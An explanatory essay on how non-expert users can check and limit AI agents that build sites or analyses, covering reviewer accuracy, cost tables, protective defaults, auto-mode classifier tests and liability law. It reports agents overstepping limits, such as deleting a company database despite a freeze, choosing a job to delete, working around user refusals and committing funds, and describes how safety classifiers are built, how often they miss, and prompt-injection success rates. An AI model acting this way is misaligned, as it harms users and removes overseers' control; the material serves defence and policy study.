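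All the models were Claude models, and the study measured how teams traded safety against cost, not whether they found bugs. Even so, the result suggests that an owner should ask the reviewer whether the whole site protects customers' data, and have it try the site as a stranger would. An owner who asks it to check only the agent's latest change may get a sound opinion of that change but learn nothing about other pages.

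### Work with no answer key

Users also want to know whether a plan is good, and AI reviewers seem to be much worse at judging this than at fairly well-defined jobs such as finding a missing login check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

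Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking is unreliable. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, because Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

Human experts are not a reliable standard here either. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed their ratings. Baig and colleagues raised the figure by keeping only ratings that the researchers felt sure of after the discussion, and pairs whose scores were far apart. A user who asks one expert about an ordinary, close choice should expect less than 77% agreement.

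For the shop owner, this means that a reviewer's list of specific flaws deserves more attention than its opinion that the design is sensible.

### Paying a human expert

The owner could also pay a developer to look at the site. In the earlier cost example, one job in ten has a serious error, redoing the work costs $100, and a developer charges $500 and catches 90% of errors. An AI review costs $2 and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound work, and the owner acts on every alarm. The figures show how much each check saves on average after its costs.

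| Check | $2,000 at stake | $20,000 at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reviewer that misses 30% | $113 | $1,373 |
| AI reviewer that misses 60% | $56 | $776 |
| Developer | −$329 | $1,291 |
| Developer, added to the reviewer that misses 30% | −$449 | $37 |
| Developer, added to the reviewer that misses 60% | −$397 | $575 |

With $2,000 at stake, the AI review is worth having even if it misses most of the agent's errors, whereas the beginner's own inspection lost about $26. With $20,000 at stake, whether to also hire a developer depends almost entirely on how many errors the agent and the reviewer share, which the owner can't know. An owner with that much at stake should probably assume the worse figure for shared errors and hire the developer.

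The developer's 90% is also an assumption. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. Judging a video is not much like testing a login, but if the developer caught only 44%, hiring a developer without an AI review would save about $376 at the higher stake.

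A business that delegates many jobs can pay an expert to check a random sample of the work that the AI reviewer has passed. The results can be used to estimate how many errors get through, including those that the agent and the reviewer both miss. If an expert who catches every error finds none in 30 jobs, the business can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the passed jobs contain an error. If the expert catches only 44% of errors, the limit rises to about 22%. With a sample of ten jobs, the limit would be about 26% even if the expert caught every error.

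The business should choose the expert's sample at random, because an expert who checks only suspicious jobs will miss the errors in jobs that look fine. When the expert finds an error, the business learns what kind of error the reviewer misses and can add a test for it.

A shop owner with only one site can't check a sample of sites, but can pay a developer to inspect the part that could do the most harm. Suppose half of the serious errors concern access to customer records, and a developer charges $100 to check only for those errors and catches 90% of them. With $20,000 at stake, this check saves about $800 on average and costs a fifth as much as a full inspection. To help choose which part to inspect, the owner can ask the AI reviewer what a stranger could do with the site and whom that would hurt.

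The inspection is also a credence good, meaning that the owner can't fully judge its quality even after receiving it. The owner should therefore agree on a fixed fee for the inspection, have the agent or another developer make any repairs, and ask the inspector to demonstrate every flaw, as with the AI reviewer.

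## Defaults that limit harm when the user cannot judge

An owner who hires nobody can still limit the damage an error does, which reduces the loss even if they never notice the error. A check, as in the earlier cost example, helps only when it detects the error. If one job in ten has a serious error and a limit reduces the loss from $2,000 to $500, the limit saves an average of $150 per job, minus the cost of setting it up and working within it. The beginner's inspection lost about $26 with the same $2,000 at stake.

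The table applies the main kinds of limit to the booking site. The host is the company that runs the site's server.

| Limit | On the booking site | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can edit the site's files but can't open the owner's email | It can leave a login check out of the files it edits |
| Isolated workspace | The agent works on a rented server that holds none of the owner's own files | Any defect in the finished site goes online with it |
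| Backups and undo | The host saves a daily copy of the appointments | Restoring a copy doesn't take records back from strangers |
| Separate test and live data | The agent builds the site with invented customers | Real records go through the same code after launch |
| Spending cap | Paid services stop at $20 a month | Features that customers need stop too |
| Delay | Deleted appointments stay recoverable for 30 days, and emails to all customers wait an hour | The delay passes unused if nobody notices a problem |
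| Secure settings in the finished site | The database refuses any request that no rule allows | The agent may write a rule that allows everyone |
| Hand-off to a qualified person | A developer must approve any page that shows personal data | The developer costs money and may miss the defect |

Most of these limits apply to what the agent does while it works. Several could have saved the company database that Replit's agent deleted, if the agent couldn't also delete the backup. But the open customer database is a defect in the finished site, so only the secure settings and the hand-off are likely to prevent it.

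A spending cap can turn a hidden defect into a visible failure. Suppose the site's code contacts a paid address-lookup service every second instead of once per booking, at a tenth of a cent each time. The site works normally, and the owner learns of the mistake from a monthly bill of about $2,600. With a $20 cap, the address search stops working within six hours, and the owner learns of the problem when somebody complains.

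A cap on an agent's spending protects the user better than an alert does. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. One user had set an alert for when the agent sent more than 40,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill by) with a message. The agent still sent more than 100,000, even when the message was just "test". Ma and colleagues recommend a ceiling that the agent can't exceed, because an alert only reports money the agent has already spent.

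The owner can also keep less data. In the previous section's example, one site in twenty had an error that exposed customer records, and $20,000 was at stake. If the loss is proportional to the number of records, deleting bookings after two months instead of two years cuts the loss to about $1,670. That saves about $920 per site on average, slightly more than the $100 inspection saved. The saving is smaller if a stranger finds the page early and comes back every month. The owner also loses the older booking history.

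### What app builders changed

The best limit for the shop owner's problem is a database that refuses every request unless a rule allows it. If the agent forgets to write a rule, the page of the day's appointments stays empty. The owner notices at once, without knowing what a login check is.

However, the agent will also notice the empty page, and the quickest fix is a rule that lets everyone read everything. The host could prevent this by letting only the owner make personal data public. Before the owner does so, the host could ask whether anyone on the internet should be able to read the customers' phone numbers, which is a question a shop owner can answer.

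Lovable, a service that builds websites from prompts, had a weaker safeguard. In May 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the competing service Replit, reported that 170 of 1,645 sites built with Lovable exposed data because their database rules were missing or inadequate. Lovable had recently added a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a site had such rules, not whether they worked, so a rule that let everyone in would have passed.

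After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback feature and started work on a planning-only mode, according to Fortune. Users therefore no longer have to rely on declaring a freeze, which hadn't stopped the agent. But separate databases don't help with a site that publishes its live data, which was the problem at Lovable.

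### Whether people keep the defaults

A non-expert needs these limits to be in place from the start, because people don't look for a setting they have never heard of.

People often keep whatever setting they are given. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with almost 74,000 participants and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. If half of people would choose an option when they have to opt in, an effect of that size means about three quarters would keep it when they have to opt out.

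The effect of defaults varied widely between the studies in the meta-analysis. Several found no significant effect, and two found the opposite effect. Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results, in which case the true average is lower. The meta-analysis predates today's AI agents. A default such as joining a pension plan requires no further action from the user, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the user repeatedly.

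Many Claude Code users changed the settings that interrupted them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without approval. About 62% had either switched off all approvals at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off. Users will probably keep a limit they rarely run into for longer than one that stops them many times a day.

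An unsafe default can last because nobody notices it. One OpenClaw user warned that the standard configuration accepted connections from anywhere, so anyone who found the computer's internet address had full administrative access. Fixing this took four changes that few non-experts could have made. Ma and colleagues want agents to ship with narrow access that users can widen, though they note that their data don't show this would have prevented an incident.

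### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that has replaced most approval prompts, sorts each action into one of three groups, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because users can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
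3. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, decides on everything else, including system commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

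More than 20 default rules cover actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data externally and switching off logs. The classifier treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

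When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. This works badly for non-experts, because they are asked to approve the most doubtful actions and can't judge them. A company could send those actions to its technical staff, but a shop owner has no such staff.

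### How often auto mode is wrong

In an experiment, Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

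Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, a somewhat more careful user could not close the gap between the testers and auto mode.

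Auto mode works less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

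Auto mode did much worse in a tougher test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on server chores such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that overstepped the user's instructions.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
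| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% | – |
| Real actions by agents at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% | – |
| Server chores described by BestHub | 81% | 19.8% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode and different definitions of "dangerous", so their rates aren't directly comparable. A language model did much of the labelling for the server chores, with some human verification. The lower rates may not hold for non-experts, who often give vague instructions.

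The figures in BestHub also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because they belonged to a group that auto mode allows without checking. The classifier would probably miss the booking site's defect too, because the agent creates it by editing a file inside the project folder, and the classifier doesn't examine such edits. The owner could reverse the edit with version control, but would first have to know it was wrong.

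### Equivalents from OpenAI and Microsoft

The closest equivalent in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Auto-review seems to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

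No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approvals switched off, so the models resisted almost all attacks without the classifier's help. The test excluded the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Isolating an agent limits the damage it can do, whether or not a classifier recognises the danger. CSO Online's *Microsoft wants to put AI agents on a short leash* (2026) reports that Microsoft has announced an "Execution Container" to confine agents while they run. The container could keep an agent away from the rest of the owner's computer, but a website built inside it has to leave the container to be useful.

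### Control before and after a run

The OpenClaw study suggests that people tolerate limits on an agent better than the work of supervising it. Ma and colleagues used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person posts by what mattered to the writer and whether the writer got it. The writer's main concern was met in 68% of posts about how well the agent had done its task, compared with 29% of posts about the work of supervising it.

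Ma and colleagues then read a sample of posts to find out why. Controls worked well when users set them before a run or applied them to the result. One person had an agent contact websites about guest articles, and the agent objected to a topic outside the person's expertise because of instructions it had been given in advance. Another kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". But controls during a run caused trouble. One user's computer kept requesting permission for things the user had already told the agent to do. Another user ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval requests never appeared.

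Users of Claude Code also seem to engage more with decisions made before the work starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, though, so the difference doesn't prove that users read them more carefully.

The finding about timing is based on about 40 excerpts from early adopters. It also concerns how users felt about control, which can differ from how well the control worked.

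A more promising proposal from the study is a completion test, which the agent's work has to pass before it counts as done. Ma and colleagues want users to write these tests, but also want agents to come with one built in. For the booking site, a built-in test could open every page and data address without logging in and stop publication if a customer's name appears, so the owner wouldn't have to think of checking for this.

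### A model that should fail the task

Limits are less reliable if the agent looks for ways around them, as Codex may have done when it continued another way after a user's refusals. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's report *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

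Suppose the host blocks public access to the customer records, so the agent can't get the appointments page to work. The agent could make the page work by copying the records into an unprotected file, but that would expose the data. Under Microsoft's rule, it should report that it couldn't finish the page. The owner would be annoyed but would know to get help.

The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The draft's general rules take priority over a user's preferences and any particular task, according to *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026). An impatient user therefore shouldn't be able to persuade a model to break them.

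Microsoft's code of conduct is so far a statement of intent. The 37-page document covers only Microsoft's own models, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, writes that it is meant to guide their development in 2027 and beyond. A rule about failing honestly also depends on other rules that the agent could break. If the host has no rule about who can read customer records, an agent that leaves them open hasn't worked around a rule.

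### Safe to run and still wrong

None of these limits makes an analysis correct. In the staff-attrition task, a company could give the agent a read-only copy of the data, no internet connection and a small budget. The agent would damage nothing, but it could still build a model with label leakage and give the manager a worthless prediction.

Here the limit has to apply to what people do with the result. The company could forbid managers to act on the predictions for six months, then compare the predictions with the list of people who had left. That comparison requires no data science. The farm cooperative could extend its advisory service to a few more farms before deciding for all of them. Both approaches delay the benefit if the analysis was right, and some decisions can't wait or be tried on a small scale.

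### Objections to protective defaults

Tight limits make an agent less useful. Anthropic acknowledges that isolating an agent takes a lot of upkeep, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Some people want an agent for that kind of access. One OpenClaw user, for example, was arranging to give theirs a phone number and a debit card.

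Limits can also replace interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though these teams may have been busier to begin with. Still, an agent with firm boundaries can plausibly work longer without anyone watching it.

Protective defaults can also seem paternalistic, since adults are entitled to take risks with their own projects. This objection is strong when someone asks an agent to sort their holiday photos, but weaker for the booking site, because its customers never agreed to have their phone numbers exposed. The owner also remains free to change a default, which takes an expert a few minutes.

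Who chooses the default is a concern because the developer may profit when an agent runs longer or users approve more. A default that suits the developer will last if most people never change it.

Users can switch protections off, as many did with approval prompts. Auto mode makes this harder to do by accident. It ignores very broad permission rules while running, and Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to send them has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Leaving auto mode removes its other protections too, so it would be safer to let the user make an exception for a single action.

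Developers can also match the limits to the risk. Auto mode already does this by type of action, but it treats all edits to files in the project folder alike, whether the file is a poem or the page that serves customer records. A stricter default could apply to any project that stores other people's personal data or takes payments. Such a rule wouldn't depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

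Matching the limits to the user's skill is harder, because neither long use of an agent nor confidence shows that a person can judge its work. A product could instead test the user's knowledge when a decision depends on it. Before letting someone make a database public, it could ask who would then be able to read the records, and refer anyone who answers wrongly to a developer.

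## Who should be responsible: user, deployer or developer

If a product lets someone publish customers' phone numbers without asking such a question, and strangers copy the numbers, people will want to know who is responsible. They may mean who should have prevented the leak, who deserves the blame, or who should pay for the harm, and the answers can differ. When a delivery driver runs a red light, for example, people blame the driver, but the employer usually has to pay and an insurer provides the money.

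Under Sterz and colleagues' account, the shop owner isn't to blame for a defect they could not have known about. But the customers have still lost something, and the owner's innocence doesn't settle who should compensate them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ordinary people also separated blame from payment. They held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

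### The case for each party

The user, here the shop owner, chose the task, decided to publish the result and benefits from fewer phone calls. Only the owner knows whether the site will hold real customers' details, and whether those customers are booking haircuts or treatment for an illness. An owner who never paid for a leak would have little reason to ask whether the shop needs two years of old bookings. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people who publish what an AI wrote about someone must take reasonable steps to verify it, at least until such errors become rare.

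Unlike its employees, a deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to use) can provide training, buy a product with tighter limits and assign qualified reviewers. In the staff-attrition study, for instance, the designers' employer had data scientists who could have looked for label leakage. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of their article on accident law, describe a worker who uses a machine carelessly. The employer may know how often this happens and can buy a machine that is harder to misuse. The argument for holding the deployer responsible is weaker for small businesses, because the shop owner is both the user and the deployer and has nobody to train or assign.

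The developer can measure how often its agent leaves a database open, and one change to the agent protects every site it builds afterwards. The developer can also spread the cost of the remaining leaks. A $20,000 loss could close a small shop, but a company with many customers can insure against such losses and include the premium in its price. An American judge made this argument about manufacturers in 1944, and Nguyen and colleagues think it applies to most AI companies.

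### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. He and Hirschoff turned this into a test in which a court decides which party is in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The court doesn't have to make the comparison itself, as it would under the usual negligence test, where it decides whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

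Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that makes one user in a million lose a leg. A warning helps little, because users can't tell whether they are the one in a million. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or for a way to identify the people at risk. If it sold a reliable self-test with the product, the user might become the better party to decide. This would probably be true of a cosmetic with many substitutes, but not of a drug that is the patient's only chance of survival.

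A warning that agents sometimes expose customer data is just as unhelpful to the shop owner, who can't tell whether their site is affected. A tool that opens every page without logging in and lists the names it finds is more like the self-test. An owner who sees that list and publishes anyway has made an informed choice, so a developer that supplies the tool can reasonably claim that the owner bears some of the responsibility.

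A line in the terms of service telling users to have an expert review every site wouldn't support the same claim. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a lawnmower sold with a warning not to use it where there are stones. People will mow there anyway, so the warning shouldn't excuse the manufacturer when a stone hits a passer-by. They would decide differently if someone drove the lawnmower down a road, because the user can weigh the risks of such an unusual use better than the manufacturer.

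### What each liability rule makes people do

The economist Steven Shavell compares two rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm they cause. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court requires, which lawyers call due care. If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm, the best level of care minimises

x + p(x)·h

Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that when only the injurer can reduce the risk, either strict liability or negligence can minimise the combined cost of precautions and expected accidents. Under strict liability, the injurer bears both costs and so tries to minimise their total. Under negligence, the injurer takes due care because that is cheaper than paying for accidents, and this minimises the total if the court has set due care at the right level.

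Under strict liability, a victim who could take care but expects full compensation has no reason to do so. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who took less than due care gets nothing. With this defence, both parties take the right amount of care in Shavell's model.

For the booking site, suppose that the owner has to compensate the customers. The $20,000 loss then starts with the owner, and the rule decides whether the owner can pass it on to the agent's developer. One site in ten has a serious error, and there are three possible precautions, each of which catches errors independently of the others:

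- The developer can run an automatic test before publication, which costs $20 per site and catches 75% of errors.
- The owner can open the site without logging in and look for customer details, which takes $10 worth of time and catches half.
- The owner can hire a programmer, who charges $500 and catches 90%.

The cheapest combination is the automatic test and the owner's check, which together cost $30 and leave an average loss of $250 per site, for a total of $280. The table shows the outcome of each rule, ignoring legal costs and repairs.

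| Rule | What the developer does | What an owner who knows the risk does | Total cost per site | Total if the owner doesn't know the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer never pays | Skips the test | Checks the site and hires a programmer | $610 | $2,000 |
| Negligence | Runs the test and pays for no leaks | Checks the site and bears the remaining loss | $280 | $520 |
| Strict liability | Runs the test and pays for every leak | Skips the check | $520 | $520 |
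| Strict liability with the defence | Runs the test and pays if the owner checked | Checks the site | $280 | $520 |

Under the first rule, the developer skips the test because buyers can't see how safe its product is, so it couldn't charge more for a safer one. Shavell shows that if buyers could see this, developers would compete on safety and liability would make no difference. But non-expert buyers would find it hard to judge safety.

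Shavell also notes that the idea of a cheapest cost avoider assumes one party can prevent the accident alone. In this case neither party can, so leaving all the care to the developer costs $240 more per site than sharing it.

When the owner doesn't know the risk, the last three rules cost the same in total, but different people bear the $500 average loss. Negligence leaves it with the owner, and plain strict liability moves it to the developer. Under strict liability with the defence, the result depends on whether a court thinks the owner was careless to skip a check they had never heard of. If the court does, non-experts lose the compensation they most need. A court could instead expect owners to do only the checks that the developer had explained in plain language, which would give the developer a reason to explain them.

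Strict liability also helps when a court can't judge everything a developer should have done. A court can find out whether the developer ran a test, but it can hardly decide whether another month of training would have taught the agent to write better access rules. Under strict liability, the developer has a reason to do that training whenever it would cost less than the leaks it prevents.

### Prices, lawsuits and careless owners

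Holding developers liable raises prices. In the example, strict liability with the defence adds $270 to the price of each site, compared with $20 under negligence. Some owners who were willing to take the risk will no longer be able to afford a site.

However, the lower price under negligence can lead owners who underestimate the risk to buy a site that costs more than it is worth. Suppose a site is worth $150 to an owner before these costs, and the owner believes the risk is a tenth of its true size. Under negligence, the owner counts the remaining loss as $25 instead of $250. They expect total costs of $55, including the test and the check, so they buy the site, although its true cost is $280. Under strict liability, the price includes the full risk, so the owner doesn't buy it.

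Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Hylton (2013) cites a cost-benefit analysis by Polinsky and Shavell, which found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and a reply by Goldberg and Zipursky. The case for liability should be stronger when buyers can't judge a product's risks, since they put little pressure on the seller to reduce those risks.

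Some harm never reaches a court. If each of 200 customers loses $100 and has to sue separately, probably none of them will, and the developer saves the cost of the test. Victims who do sue over a leak must traditionally show that the defendant more likely than not caused it. If there is a 40% chance that the agent's defect caused a $20,000 leak, they get nothing, whereas a rule that awards damages in proportion to that probability would give them $8,000.

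Courts also tend to reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls this a serious mistake, because it exempts common dangerous activities. The exemption could apply to agents, because many people already use them.

### The moral crumple zone

These rules assume that courts and the public can tell who controlled the agent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they often blame the wrong person, someone who had only limited control over the automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its designers.

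Elish's main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the pipes and the designers had left out the gauge.

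The shop owner also relies on a misleading display, a website that works. But unlike the operators, who couldn't choose their control room, the owner chose the agent and could have kept the site offline. It may be fair to blame the owner for publishing something they knew they couldn't check, but not for failing to notice that a login check was missing. Treating these as the same fault turns the owner into a crumple zone.

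Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the blame they first put on an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault in short stories, including one in which an AI deleted business data. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that offered the AI.

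| One participant's verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the AI included | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| With the AI excluded | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

When the AI was no longer assigned a share of the blame, part of its share went to the victim or user instead of the company in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. Many of these participants had scaled up the other shares in proportion. After allowing for that, the blame still shifted towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts. Participants read short descriptions and didn't discuss them, so a real jury might do better or worse.

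One participant put most of the blame for the deleted data on the AI and none on the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A developer could encourage this view by describing its agent as an independent colleague. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depends on who is blamed, designers and operators can point to the agent's autonomy, and so benefit from failing to control the agent.

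### When an oversight rule makes things worse

A law that requires human review can create a crumple zone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame to the operator when something goes wrong. If a city uses an algorithm to flag benefit fraud, for example, and the caseworker who reviews the flags confirms nearly all of them, most of the algorithm's mistakes will go through with the caseworker's approval.

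Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public would review the evidence. Governments haven't moved far in this direction. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI.

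If Green's argument were applied to agents, a developer could count the user's review as a safeguard only if it showed that typical users can do the review. For silent defects, the existing evidence would weigh against the developer, since beginners in the programming experiment resolved only about one in six.

Green's argument concerns governments, which impose their systems on people, whereas the shop owner chose a product. There is also no public body to examine every agent a shop might use. A weak check can still be worth doing when the stakes are high, as the earlier cost example showed. Green's point is that nobody should use that check to justify releasing an unsafe product.

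### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI has no intentions in the human sense, so such rules could let people escape liability by using AI. They propose treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judging the people behind them by what a reasonable person would have done.

This makes people who use an AI responsible for what it does on their behalf. People who train or supervise it are responsible if they do so carelessly, and those who host it for others must make it reasonably safe in ordinary use. A warning doesn't excuse careless design. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further and proposes that the law treat an AI's conduct as intentional for certain purposes, without making the AI a legal person. The difference hardly matters for a missing login check, because nobody intended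 the omission.

Whether a non-expert user is negligent depends largely on who counts as a reasonable person. Nearly every shop owner who uses an agent would fail the standard of a competent web developer, but nearly all would meet that of a typical shop owner. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that users often can't foresee an agent's decisions, but that negligence law may reach more of them as the risks become widely known. News reports of exposed databases therefore weaken an owner's claim that the risk was unforeseeable, even though an owner who has read them may still not know how to check for an exposed database.

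*Operational Agency* (2026) assigns most of the responsibility to the developer when the user is naive. It also argues that a developer can't excuse itself by blaming the user for not stepping in if its own design hid what the agent was doing. The design didn't literally hide anything from the shop owner, who could open the trace, but an entry the owner can't interpret gives them no more chance to step in than a missing one.

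### Duties of loyalty and professional care

A programmer who builds a website for a client owes the client competent work. If the client uses an agent instead, it isn't clear who owes that duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent can't owe anyone a duty, so the law must move it to someone else, such as the deployer. Ayres and Balkin hold that replacing a person with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care, and that a company whose AI does the work of a trusted adviser owes its clients the highest care.

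A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the user's interests before its own. It could bar a developer that charges by usage from letting its agent write needlessly long code. It does little about honest mistakes, which call for a duty of professional care. Under that duty, a company selling an agent to build booking sites would have to ensure that the agent takes the care a competent programmer would, such as asking who may see the customer records.

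Developers can object that they don't see the context. A programmer visits the shop, but a company that supplies a general-purpose model can't know whether a list of names belongs to real customers or to characters in a play. This is a good argument against requiring developers to know everything about the user's business, but a weaker one against requiring them to make the agent ask the owner, because the agent has the owner's request and the site's files.

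In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would divide liability according to who controlled the part of the work that caused the harm. In one case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Because the agent chose how to pursue Heyneman's goal, Yao would look first at whether the product had a spending cap or asked for confirmation, though a user who knowingly let the agent act without restrictions could share the fault.

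Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers must:

- get confirmation before actions that are irreversible, costly, legally significant or likely to affect other people
- show how uncertain the agent's advice is and where it comes from
- have the agent check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal
- keep records that nobody can secretly alter

Courts could apply this standard fairly easily, because they would only need to check whether a product has these features. But approval prompts count as features, and users approve most of them. A developer could meet the standard with a confirmation the owner doesn't understand, then cite the owner's click as evidence of consent. The standard would protect non-experts better if it required the confirmation to describe the consequence, for example that strangers could read customers' phone numbers.

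In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey the law. Such an agent should refuse an owner who tells it to publish customers' data illegally. It could still publish the data by accident if it didn't notice that the page containing it was public.

### Insurance and refusals

Insurance can cover a loss without anyone having to prove blame, and it need not make people careless. In the example, the average loss per site is $1,000 with only the owner's check and $250 when the developer's test is added. An insurer that can see whether the developer runs the $20 test can therefore charge about $750 less when it is run. Shavell points out that if insurers can't observe care, policies will usually cover only part of the loss, which leaves the insured a reason to be careful.

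Agents can be hard to insure because the same error can affect many customers at once. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. If one update made an agent leave the same page open in 10,000 shops, and each shop lost $20,000, the claims would total $200 million.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making an agent's creator or operator liable at first, then moving gradually to insurance and collateral that the agent itself posts. It warns that liable sponsors will keep tight control and limit what agents can do. A non-expert may welcome tight limits, but a developer could also make its agent refuse to build any site that stores personal data. A richer shop would then hire a programmer, while a poorer one would go without or use a riskier product. Refusals therefore do the most harm to the people who benefit most from an agent.

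### Requiring an expert's approval

The law could also require a qualified person to approve certain work before it goes into use, as it often does for buildings. Under Yao's closest rule, a professional such as a lawyer or doctor remains responsible for verifying a system's advice if the product gives them adequate information about its sources and uncertainty. The rule doesn't help a shop owner who has no such professional.

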